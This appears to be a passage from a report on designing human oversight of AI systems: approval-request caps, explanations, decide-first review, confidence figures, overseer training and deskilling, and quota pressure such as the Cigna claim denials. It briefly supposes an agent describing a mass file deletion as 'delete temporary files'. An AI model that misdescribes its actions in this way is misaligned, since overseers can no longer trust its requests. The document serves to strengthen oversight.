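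The IChemE Safety Centre warns that these figures suit large plants with a central control room and that other industries need to adjust them. Many workplaces fall far short of these targets. When Lloyd's Register compared alarm records from 11 ships with them, it found too many alarms whenever something went wrong and an overwhelming number of nuisance alarms. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that alarms peaked at 4,691 in ten minutes, and that crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits. Users of coding agents do something similar when they tell the agent to stop asking for permission.

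### Rules for AI alerts and approval requests

An approval request differs from an alarm in one important way. An alarm means that something is wrong, while most approval requests arrive when nothing is. By the industrial definition, nearly all of them are nuisance alarms. The rules still carry over, with some changes:

| Industrial rule | Version for AI |
|---|---|
| Every alarm has a defined response | Ask only when a sensible overseer might say no, and say what happens after each answer |
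| The operator has time to respond | Show the deadline, and what the system will do if nobody answers |
| Few alarms have high priority | Rank requests by the harm they could do and how hard it would be to undo |
| Each operator has a tolerable alarm rate | Cap the requests per person, and make the system wait when it reaches the cap |
| Operators can hide a nuisance alarm for a limited time | Let permissions expire, so "always allow" becomes "allow for the next hour" |

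When applying the first rule, designers should decide which actions need approval by how much harm each could do, not by how often users approve it. A company that sees users approve 99% of requests to delete files might misapply the rule and stop asking about deletions. But if tired users approved without reading, the approval rate is not evidence that deletions are safe. A program can block an action that nobody should ever approve and log one that can do no damage, without asking the user in either case. HPOG similarly asks, in a checklist for industrial alarm systems, whether some alarms prompt operators to take an action that the company should have automated.

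The right cap depends on how long a proper check takes:

requests per hour = 60 × share of time spent checking / minutes per check

A benefits reviewer who needs eight minutes per file and spends 80% of the time checking can handle six files an hour, or one every ten minutes, which matches the target for control rooms. A developer who can check a command in one minute and spends a quarter of the time supervising an agent can handle 15 requests an hour. If the agent needs more approvals than that, it should work in a protected copy of the project where mistakes do no harm, or stop and wait. Most office AI systems are easier to pause than a refinery, so a flood of alerts can trigger an automatic pause.

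The wording of a request should let the overseer judge it without trusting the agent. In the earlier example, the request should read "Delete 4,212 files from the folder Customers. No backup exists." instead of "delete temporary files". A program other than the agent should supply the folder name, the file count and the backup status.

An alert for someone on the loop needs the same care. Suppose the benefits system has recommended 900 suspensions by 10 a.m., when it normally recommends 250. A useful alert would include both numbers, an instruction to pause outgoing decisions and open ten of the files, and the payment run's 4 p.m. closing time. If the alert were only "Unusual activity detected", the supervisor would have to work out what to do.

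### Explanations

Designers often add explanations, such as a list of the factors that most influenced a score or a paragraph of reasons, so that an overseer can spot bad reasoning. In a 2024 review, Fok and Weld concluded that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, unless the explanation helps the person verify the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to software. A longer account of an agent's reasoning takes more time to read but provides no new way to tell whether the code is right.

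In the benefits office, an explanation could read "The claimant's employment pattern is inconsistent with continued eligibility." A reviewer can agree or disagree with that, but can't check it. If the explanation instead reads "Employer record 4471 shows wages paid to the claimant on 2 June," the reviewer can open the record. Checking it takes less time than investigating the case from the beginning, and the reviewer will find out if the record belongs to someone else with the same name.

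A plausible explanation can also increase reliance on a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and others in which explanations from a language model made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. In this online experiment, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI, and some also saw which features had influenced each piece of advice. The researchers counted how often participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI, much like the harmful switches in the pathology study. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. This perception directly reduced harmful switches, but it also increased participants' trust in the AI's competence and led them to place more responsibility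 on it, both of which were associated with more switches. The researchers found no comparable effects when the AI's advice was correct.

Matschak and colleagues controlled who saw explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so the evidence that trust and responsibility caused the extra mistakes is correlational. The link with responsibility fits Skitka's finding that students who felt an aid had taken over responsibility tended to make more errors. Classifying prices online carries little risk, and participants might feel more responsible if their decision could stop someone's income.

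Explanations of what agents have done have similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Faster checking is useful, but a manager who relied on these participants' opinions might overestimate how much the screen had helped.

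### Deciding first

Researchers use "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. A screen might delay the answer or hide it until the person asks for it. Decide-first review is the strictest common version.

Much of the current interest in cognitive forcing goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that it reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But an overseer also has to accept good advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites the 2021 paper among interventions that reduce overreliance without making people better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

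*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result from a trial in which 48 participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

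The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, which was worse than the AI alone, and 58% of the time in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have scored 100%. Participants who saw the AI's answer before deciding scored 65% in that block, and those who decided first scored 52%, close to chance.

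The group that decided first didn't get significantly worse from block to block at hearing heart murmurs before they saw the AI's answer, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their first answers fell anyway. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

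The trial had 24 people in each group and their scores varied widely, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. It is better evidence that deciding first doesn't reliably protect an overseer against a failing system. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so haste doesn't explain the result. But the decline was unusually steep, and a doctor who could examine the patient might have been less swayed by the AI.

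In the logic puzzles described earlier, by contrast, deciding first did reduce overreliance under a timer. One possible reason is that participants who disagreed with the AI could go back to the puzzle's rules and see who was right, whereas a doctor who hears a murmur and then reads "normal" can only listen to the same recording again. If this is correct, decide-first review should work best when the overseer can check independent evidence after disagreeing with the system, though neither experiment tested that.

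### Showing how sure the system is

A system can also display how likely its output is to be correct, so that overseers spend their time on the doubtful cases. Schlicker and colleagues recommend such indicators for medical AI, but their trial didn't include one.

People who check a lot of outputs want help choosing where to look. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on areas where they knew the AI was weak. The workshops recorded what participants thought of these approaches but didn't measure whether the approaches helped them catch more errors.

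A useful confidence figure must be calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 outputs marked "90%" are correct. It must also tend to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. In the benefits office, where 95% of recommendations are right, a system that marked every file "95%" would be calibrated but would not show reviewers which files to check.

Suppose instead that the system marked 240 files a day as 80% likely to be correct and the other 960 as 98.75% likely. If both figures were accurate, the first group would contain 48 of the day's 60 errors. Checking those 240 files at eight minutes each would take 32 of the 48 hours that ten reviewers have at 80% utilisation. They could use the other 16 hours to check 120 randomly chosen files from the second group.

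Mistaken identity could defeat this arrangement. A different person with the same first name, surname and home town may look like an excellent match, so the worst mistakes would be among the files the system rated most certain. Calibration can also go out of date. In the heart-sound trial, the 96% figure described past performance and gave participants no information about the recording in front of them.

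Even an accurate confidence figure can lead reviewers to defer to the model. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions hides its model's risk rating from staff for this reason. The benefits office could use the figure to decide which files reviewers see first and how much time they get for each, and leave it off the screen where they make the decision.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

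The last remedy is to show the overseer the original material that should support the output. Its advantage over an explanation is that the AI didn't write it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the two by asking participants to judge whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Some had only the full document, some also had passages that a search program had picked out of it, and some had an explanation from a language model. Both aids made people more efficient than the full document alone, but those with explanations relied more on the AI's answers and became worse at detecting wrong ones. The paper calls the passages a good compromise for simple checks, and suggests that checking against the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones.

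In legal work, Norkute and others found that highlighting the source text reduced the time experts spent on editing. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), which describes that study, argues that highlighting a possible mistake still leaves the expert to find the right information and make the correction. A screen should therefore show a suggested correction next to the evidence.

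A program that selects evidence for a reader can mislead by omission. A search for passages about a claimant's job may find the contract and miss the letter of dismissal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that selection helps only if the reader can get to what the program left out and inspect the rule it used to choose.

The order in which the screen shows the evidence and the AI's answer also matters. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows a summary of the evidence before it reveals the AI's answer, and lets users open the details where they have doubts. This resembles decide-first review, except that users don't have to record a judgement before seeing the answer. It is still unclear whether this reduces the work of checking or just moves it to another stage.

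Breaking up the check on the screen and keeping one reviewer responsible for the whole file is probably safer than dividing the evidence among several people, each with one small check. In experiments by Saunders and others in 2020, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes, each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but individual judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

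### What the remedies cost in time

Only decide-first review has times measured both with and without a timer, and these come from the logic puzzles. The other times in this table are rough estimates, which each office should replace with its own.

| Remedy | Effect on time per case | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of 100 words | Adds about 25 seconds of reading | Likely to encourage acceptance if nobody has time to check it |
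| Decide-first review | Added 3 seconds without a timer and 14 with one | Still reduced overreliance in the puzzles |
| Confidence figure | Adds a second or two | Unknown, and may encourage deference |
| Source evidence beside the answer | Saves the time spent finding it | Promising because it saves time, but untested with a deadline |

If each of the benefits office's 1,200 daily files came with a 100-word explanation, reviewers would spend a combined total of more than eight hours a day reading them.

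The puzzle times also suggest that decide-first review works by making it harder to skip the thinking, since the screen won't continue without an answer. The timer cut 35 seconds from each puzzle for people who saw the AI's answer first, but only 24 seconds for those who decided first. People can still type anything to get past the question, though, and some probably will after a few hundred files.

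### Redesigning one approval screen

Suppose the benefits system recommends suspending payments to a claimant called Maria Silva. The reviewer sees her name, the words "Undeclared full-time work since 2 June" and "Match confidence: 97%". Below them is a large "Approve" button, which the Enter key also triggers. A small "Reject" link opens a form that asks for a written reason and a supervisor's consent. The original records are in two other programs and take four minutes to find.

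This screen makes approval easy and checking slow.

The new screen opens with the two records, copied directly from the original databases:

| | Claimant's file | Employer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Silva | Maria Silva |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1986 | 9 November 1971 |
| Address | 12 Mill Lane | 40 Station Road |

One question, "Are these the same person?", appears below them with three buttons of equal size labelled "Yes", "No" and "Can't tell". No button is preselected, and the confidence figure no longer appears.

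If the reviewer chooses "No", the program rejects the recommendation without requiring the supervisor's agreement, fills in the reason and sends a copy to the team that maintains the matching software. Choosing "Can't tell" passes the file to a colleague who has time to telephone, and Ms Silva keeps her payments in the meantime. If the reviewer chooses "Yes", the screen shows the recommendation, the date of the income record and the date of the next payment. If that record is more than a month old, the program asks the claimant to confirm her income before anyone can approve the suspension.

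On the office's existing estimates for the old screen, and some assumptions about the new one, the times would be:

| Step | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding both records | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Comparing them | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Answering the identity question | None | 15 seconds |
| Deciding | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Recording the decision | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 8 minutes | 4 minutes 15 seconds |

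The identity question is a weak form of decide-first review, because the queue contains only files in which the system has already matched the two records. Reviewers know the expected answer is "Yes", and it will be right for 1,155 of the 1,200 files. The office could make the answer less predictable by mixing in pairs of records that the system hadn't matched.

Highlighting the differences would speed up the comparison, but the office should limit highlights as strictly as a control room limits alarms. If a fifth of the correctly matched claimants had moved house, the screen would highlight the address in 231 correctly matched files a day, far more than the 45 cases of mistaken identity. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore the colour. Two records of the same person are much less likely to show different dates of birth, so a different date of birth should get a bright highlight and a different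 address a faint one at most.

At 80% utilisation, the ten reviewers could properly check about 677 files a day with the new screen, compared with 360 before. The other 523 would still be waiting at the end of the day. The old screen had a counter that showed how many files were left. The new one should leave it out, because it would mainly hurry people who are already working at the right speed.

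## Training overseers and keeping their skills

On the redesigned screen, the overseer judges whether two records belong to the same person, which a new employee could do on their first day. Most overseers need to know more. A radiologist has to recognise an early tumour, and an engineer has to see why a command is dangerous. People usually learn such things by doing the work that the AI system now does for them.

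The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator gets the tasks that are left, which may have little to do with each other.
2. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.
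3. At that moment something is probably wrong with the plant too, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.
4. The operator has less skill than before, because skills fade when people don't use them.
5. The operator also knows less about what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.
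6. The better the automation, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge raised another problem that training may not solve. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. An operator whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision may not be able to check it reliably.

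Some doctors think medicine is approaching this point. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three others. They expect care to get worse when doctors correct an AI that performs better than they do, which is consistent with the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. They blame doctors' distrust of algorithms and deskilling, the loss of skill through lack of use. Two of the four have financial interests in AI companies, and most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Training could help if deskilling is part of the cause, but it would do little where AI makes a decision better than even a well-practised doctor, unless the doctor has evidence that the AI lacks.

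### Which cases automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's first step fits some AI systems better than others. A customer service program that answers simple questions and passes on the rest leaves its staff with the hard ones. But the cases a machine gets wrong aren't always hard for a person. In the benefits office, reviewers see every recommendation and can easily spot the identity errors with both records on the screen.

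The reviewers still lose practice, because they no longer gather the records and work out claims themselves. Someone who has done that many times may notice that a file is missing a letter of dismissal, while someone who has only compared records on a screen probably won't.

An agent can also lead people to take on work they never knew how to do. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Overseeing the agent then requires a skill the developer never learned.

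### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good group for studying skill loss because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off.

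The pilots could still handle the aircraft. While flying by hand towards the airport, they strayed from only one of 96 assigned courses. They missed assigned speeds somewhat more often than when using the autopilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. When the researchers took away the computer that tracks the route, only one of the 16 flew the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. None of the 16 had been practising this kind of navigation.

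The researchers also made instruments give false readings and switched off the warnings that would normally report the fault:

| Faulty reading | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed a problem, but they often still flew at the wrong altitude or speed. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 flew so slowly that they set off the stall warning, and half of all the pilots set it off at least four times.

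Pilots who said their regular training included practice in dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

The study has no record of how well these pilots navigated earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The researchers also told the copilot not to offer the help a colleague normally would. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others, described by Casner and colleagues, gives stronger evidence of forgetting. Mengelkoch's team trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and sense of where the aircraft was had become significantly worse.

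Mind-wandering may explain some of the difference between pilots. The researchers asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following what the computer is doing may help pilots keep their skills, or inattentive people may just be worse at navigating.

Thinking skills faded, which is worrying for overseers of AI because checking a diagnosis or a block of code is almost entirely thinking and involves very little hand-eye skill.

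### Air France 447

Casner's airspeed test resembled a real emergency. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The flight control system rejected the unreliable data, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft fell from its cruising altitude of 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

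The BEA, France's accident investigator, published its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*, about Air France Flight 447, in 2012. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither of the two copilots at the controls called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. They pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and did not recover although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

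The crash strongly supports the part of Bainbridge's argument about taking over from automation. The pilots had seconds to understand the situation, with false information, just when flying had become unusually difficult. The crash is weaker evidence that automation erodes skills. The autopilot normally did the flying at high altitude, and neither copilot had been trained to do it by hand with unreliable airspeed, so they had no such skill to lose.

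According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA recommended that simulators reproduce abnormal situations more realistically and that training scenarios include the effects of surprise. A pilot who knows beforehand that an exercise is about airspeed has little left to diagnose.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

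Budzyń and others (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 experienced doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

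Because the study was observational, the fall may have other causes. The researchers didn't assign examinations to AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have differed before and after. The fall remained after they adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts.

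A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
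|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences such as patients' ages, the only statistically significant improvement was among less experienced doctors while they were using AI. They didn't clearly keep that improvement afterwards, so the program seems to have helped them without teaching them much.

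The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like but may have got used to waiting for the program to mark it. Like them, an overseer uses a system that usually works but might fail on the next case, so a habit of waiting for it would do harm even if the overseer's skill were intact.

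The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling, either. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI and may have paid it little attention, in which case using it would have eroded their skills less. Their figures are compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a slight improvement. The trial also excluded the smallest growths, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

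A Japanese-led study by Okumura and others, discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after their hospital introduced it. The study lasted three years, long enough that improvement through ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. On present evidence, an organisation should expect some risk of a decline and measure any that occurs, but should not assume it will be as large as the one in Poland.

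### Knowing the task

Training can cover the task itself, how the overseer's particular system fails, or automation bias in general. These kinds have different effects, and the cheapest is probably the least useful on its own.

Knowledge of the task gives considerable protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and others showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a real product's would be, so these figures don't predict errors in a clinic. They do show that experience isn't enough, which agrees with the earlier evidence of complacency among experts.

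### Knowing how this system fails

Overseers can't learn from general knowledge of a job that a program confuses people with the same name. They also need to know what the system does in each of its settings. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 set up their automatic throttle wrongly, relied on it to control the aircraft's speed when it was not doing so, and crashed at San Francisco. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues, whose team included flight safety staff from Lufthansa, use the accident as a warning for hospitals.

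Trainers can describe an automated aid's failures or let trainees experience them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the second approach in a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Trainees who had experienced the aid's failures later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't, though still not always thoroughly enough.

The effect was narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced alarms that failed to sound, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. The first group monitored the plant better and made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as often.

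With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it would be unwise to show trainees one type of failure and expect them to become careful about every type. Skitka's students, described earlier, showed the opposite pattern. Explaining both kinds of error to them reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged. A course that combined explanation with practice on both kinds might work better than the training in either experiment, although neither tested that.

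Failures seem to make a strong impression. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that participants' bad experiences with an aid had stronger effects than their good ones. That is encouraging for trainers, who can't spend weeks on practice, but it also means a trainee who sees too many failures may come to distrust a good system and reject correct outputs.

### Warning people about automation bias

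The evidence for general courses is poor, although they are the easiest kind of training to buy and an employer might think one is enough to meet the EU's duty to support AI literacy.

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

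The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores average all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the course reduced their vulnerability because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm from wrong advice.

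Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have had this effect. A 2021 experiment by Gaube and others supports them. According to Sánchez, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it appeared to come from an AI or a human expert. The objection weakens the claim that the doctors had a special bias towards machines. But the wrong diagnoses are no less serious, and an overseer whose job is to catch wrong advice has failed whatever its source.

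The objection does affect what a course should teach. If people are bad at resisting wrong advice from anyone, a lecture on the psychology of automation leaves out much of the problem. Trainees would gain more from learning which fact would show that an answer is wrong, and where to find that fact.

### A programme for the benefits office

The benefits office could begin with an entry standard. Ong and colleagues suggest that trainee doctors might do without AI tools in clinical care until they have basic competence. The office could have each new reviewer decide 120 old claims from the original records before seeing the system. A senior caseworker would already have investigated these claims fully, so the reviewer could check each decision after making it. Bainbridge argued that people develop usable knowledge only by applying it and learning whether it worked.

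Trainees would next practice on the system's own past failures. Most should be wrong recommendations, such as one based on a namesake's job that appeared on the claimant's file. Others should be omissions, such as a letter of dismissal that the system left out. Some sessions could contain many errors, so that trainees learn what they look like. At least one should contain as few as the real queue, so that they also learn how dull the search is. Trainers should tell trainees that these are practice files, because Bainbridge warns that people stop trusting a system that is artificially made to fail more often.

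Regular unaided work would help maintain the skill afterwards. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of unaided practice for doctors, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* says employers should require such practice rather than rely on individuals' good intentions. Reviewers could do the unaided work already suggested as a remedy for inattention, but at a lower rate of four closed claims a week. The results would also show whether their judgement was getting worse.

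The office also needs simulator sessions for events too rare to learn from at work. A copy of the software with old files would be enough. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, and that only training for fast physical reactions required an expensive, realistic one. One session might begin as an ordinary morning and then stage the surge of 5,000 suspensions described earlier. In another, the system might go down without warning, much like the "surprise breaks" from AI that Ong and colleagues recommend.

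Training sessions should teach general strategies as well as particular responses, because trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. One useful strategy comes from pilots, who reduce the automation step by step or switch it off when they no longer understand what it is doing.

Finally, reviewers should requalify. Other industries do this at fixed intervals:

- The EU requires airline pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, according to Ong and colleagues, an average of 16 hours a year.
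- US pilots lose the right to fly on instruments alone after six months of inactivity, according to Casner and colleagues.
- US reactor operators go through a requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months and take an operating test every year.

These intervals suit aircraft and reactors, and no experiment has established the right ones for overseers of AI. The office could start with a yearly test and repeat the entry test for anyone who has been away for six months. Someone who fails would work alongside a colleague until they pass. The pilots in the 1971 experiment had lost much of their procedural skill after four months, so the office has to rely on the weekly claims to prevent a decline between yearly tests.

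### What the programme costs

With 30 minutes for each unaided claim, the programme might take this much of each reviewer's time:

| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Before starting: 120 unaided claims | 60 |
| Before starting: practice on past failures | 9 |
| Before starting: entry test | 6 |
| Every year: four unaided claims a week for 44 weeks | 88 |
| Every year: four simulator sessions of three hours | 12 |
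| Every year: requalification test | 6 |

A new reviewer would need 75 hours of training before checking a live file, which is two and a half weeks at six hours a day. After that, training would take 106 hours a year, or about 8% of the 1,320 hours a reviewer works in 220 days.

With the redesigned screen, checking 1,200 files a day takes 85 hours, which requires 18 reviewers at 80% utilisation. If each reviewer also spends 106 hours a year on training, the office needs 20. Reducing the unaided claims from four a week to two would cut that to 19. The office would also have to pay senior caseworkers to investigate the practice claims, though all the reviewers could use the same claims.

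Managers will be tempted to cut the claims that overseers assess without the AI first, because these take the most time and don't shorten the queue. If they do, the yearly test matters more, because it may be the only way to find out how the cut has affected overseers' skills.

### When nobody learns the task without AI

All of this assumes that somebody in the office already knows how to decide a claim. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience. Ong and colleagues call the equivalent in medicine "never skilling" and consider it a more fundamental concern for young clinicians than losing skills they already have.

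There is still little direct evidence of it. Ong and colleagues cite research in which learners gained shallower knowledge from AI tools than from studying by themselves. The Norwegian trial is only partly reassuring. Even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so it provides little evidence about doctors who have used AI since their first patient.

In the benefits office, the effects might take years to appear. Reviewers who had only ever worked with the system could still compare two dates of birth, but they might not know how to establish the facts independently when a claimant appealed. Once the senior caseworkers had retired, nobody could investigate the practice claims or mark the entry test, so the office could no longer tell that its reviewers were getting worse. It might start using the system's own answers as the marking scheme, and reviewers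 would then pass by agreeing with the system.

The office would also have no fallback if the system failed. Deciding 1,200 claims by hand takes 600 hours, so even 20 skilled reviewers could handle only 240 a day, but they could at least choose the most urgent claims and decide them correctly.

An organisation should preserve the skills that its checks, appeals and fallbacks depend on, but it doesn't have to preserve every skill. An overseer who never has to do a task may not need to be good at it, and few people regret that caseworkers no longer add up payments on paper. The organisation should list the skills it needs to keep while it still employs people who have done the work without AI, because they know which skills belong on the list.

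## Staffing, targets and the authority to say no

Training can teach overseers to recognise a wrong output, but their employer can still make that skill hard to use. A quota may leave no time to check, or a rejection may take ten times as long to record as an approval. Managers may investigate overrides but not approvals, or give none of the overseers the power to pause the system. Few organisations admit to any of this, so an outsider has to infer it from records such as time stamps, override rates and appeals.

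### Quotas and the time they leave

Anyone who knows how many decisions a person made, and how many hours they worked, can calculate the most time they could have spent on each:

maximum time per decision = time worked / decisions made

For the benefits office this comes to three minutes per file, less than a proper check takes even with the redesigned screen. A long file should take longer than a short one, so if the time stamps show that both take the same time, the reviewer probably isn't reading either.

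The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known example. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Software called PxDx flagged tests and treatments that Cigna didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

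Each month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone who spent eight hours a day on those claims for 40 days would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, runs only after the patient has had the treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It describes PxDx as simple code matching, not AI, and says medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides' lawyers, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on published research.

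That last argument has some force. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, a doctor may need very little time to confirm the mismatch. But in that case the doctor's signature adds almost nothing to the software's result, and the patient receives a letter that makes it look as if a doctor judged the test medically unnecessary.

Sometimes the file contains a reason to pay that the codes don't show. ProPublica describes a patient who appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. But in one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

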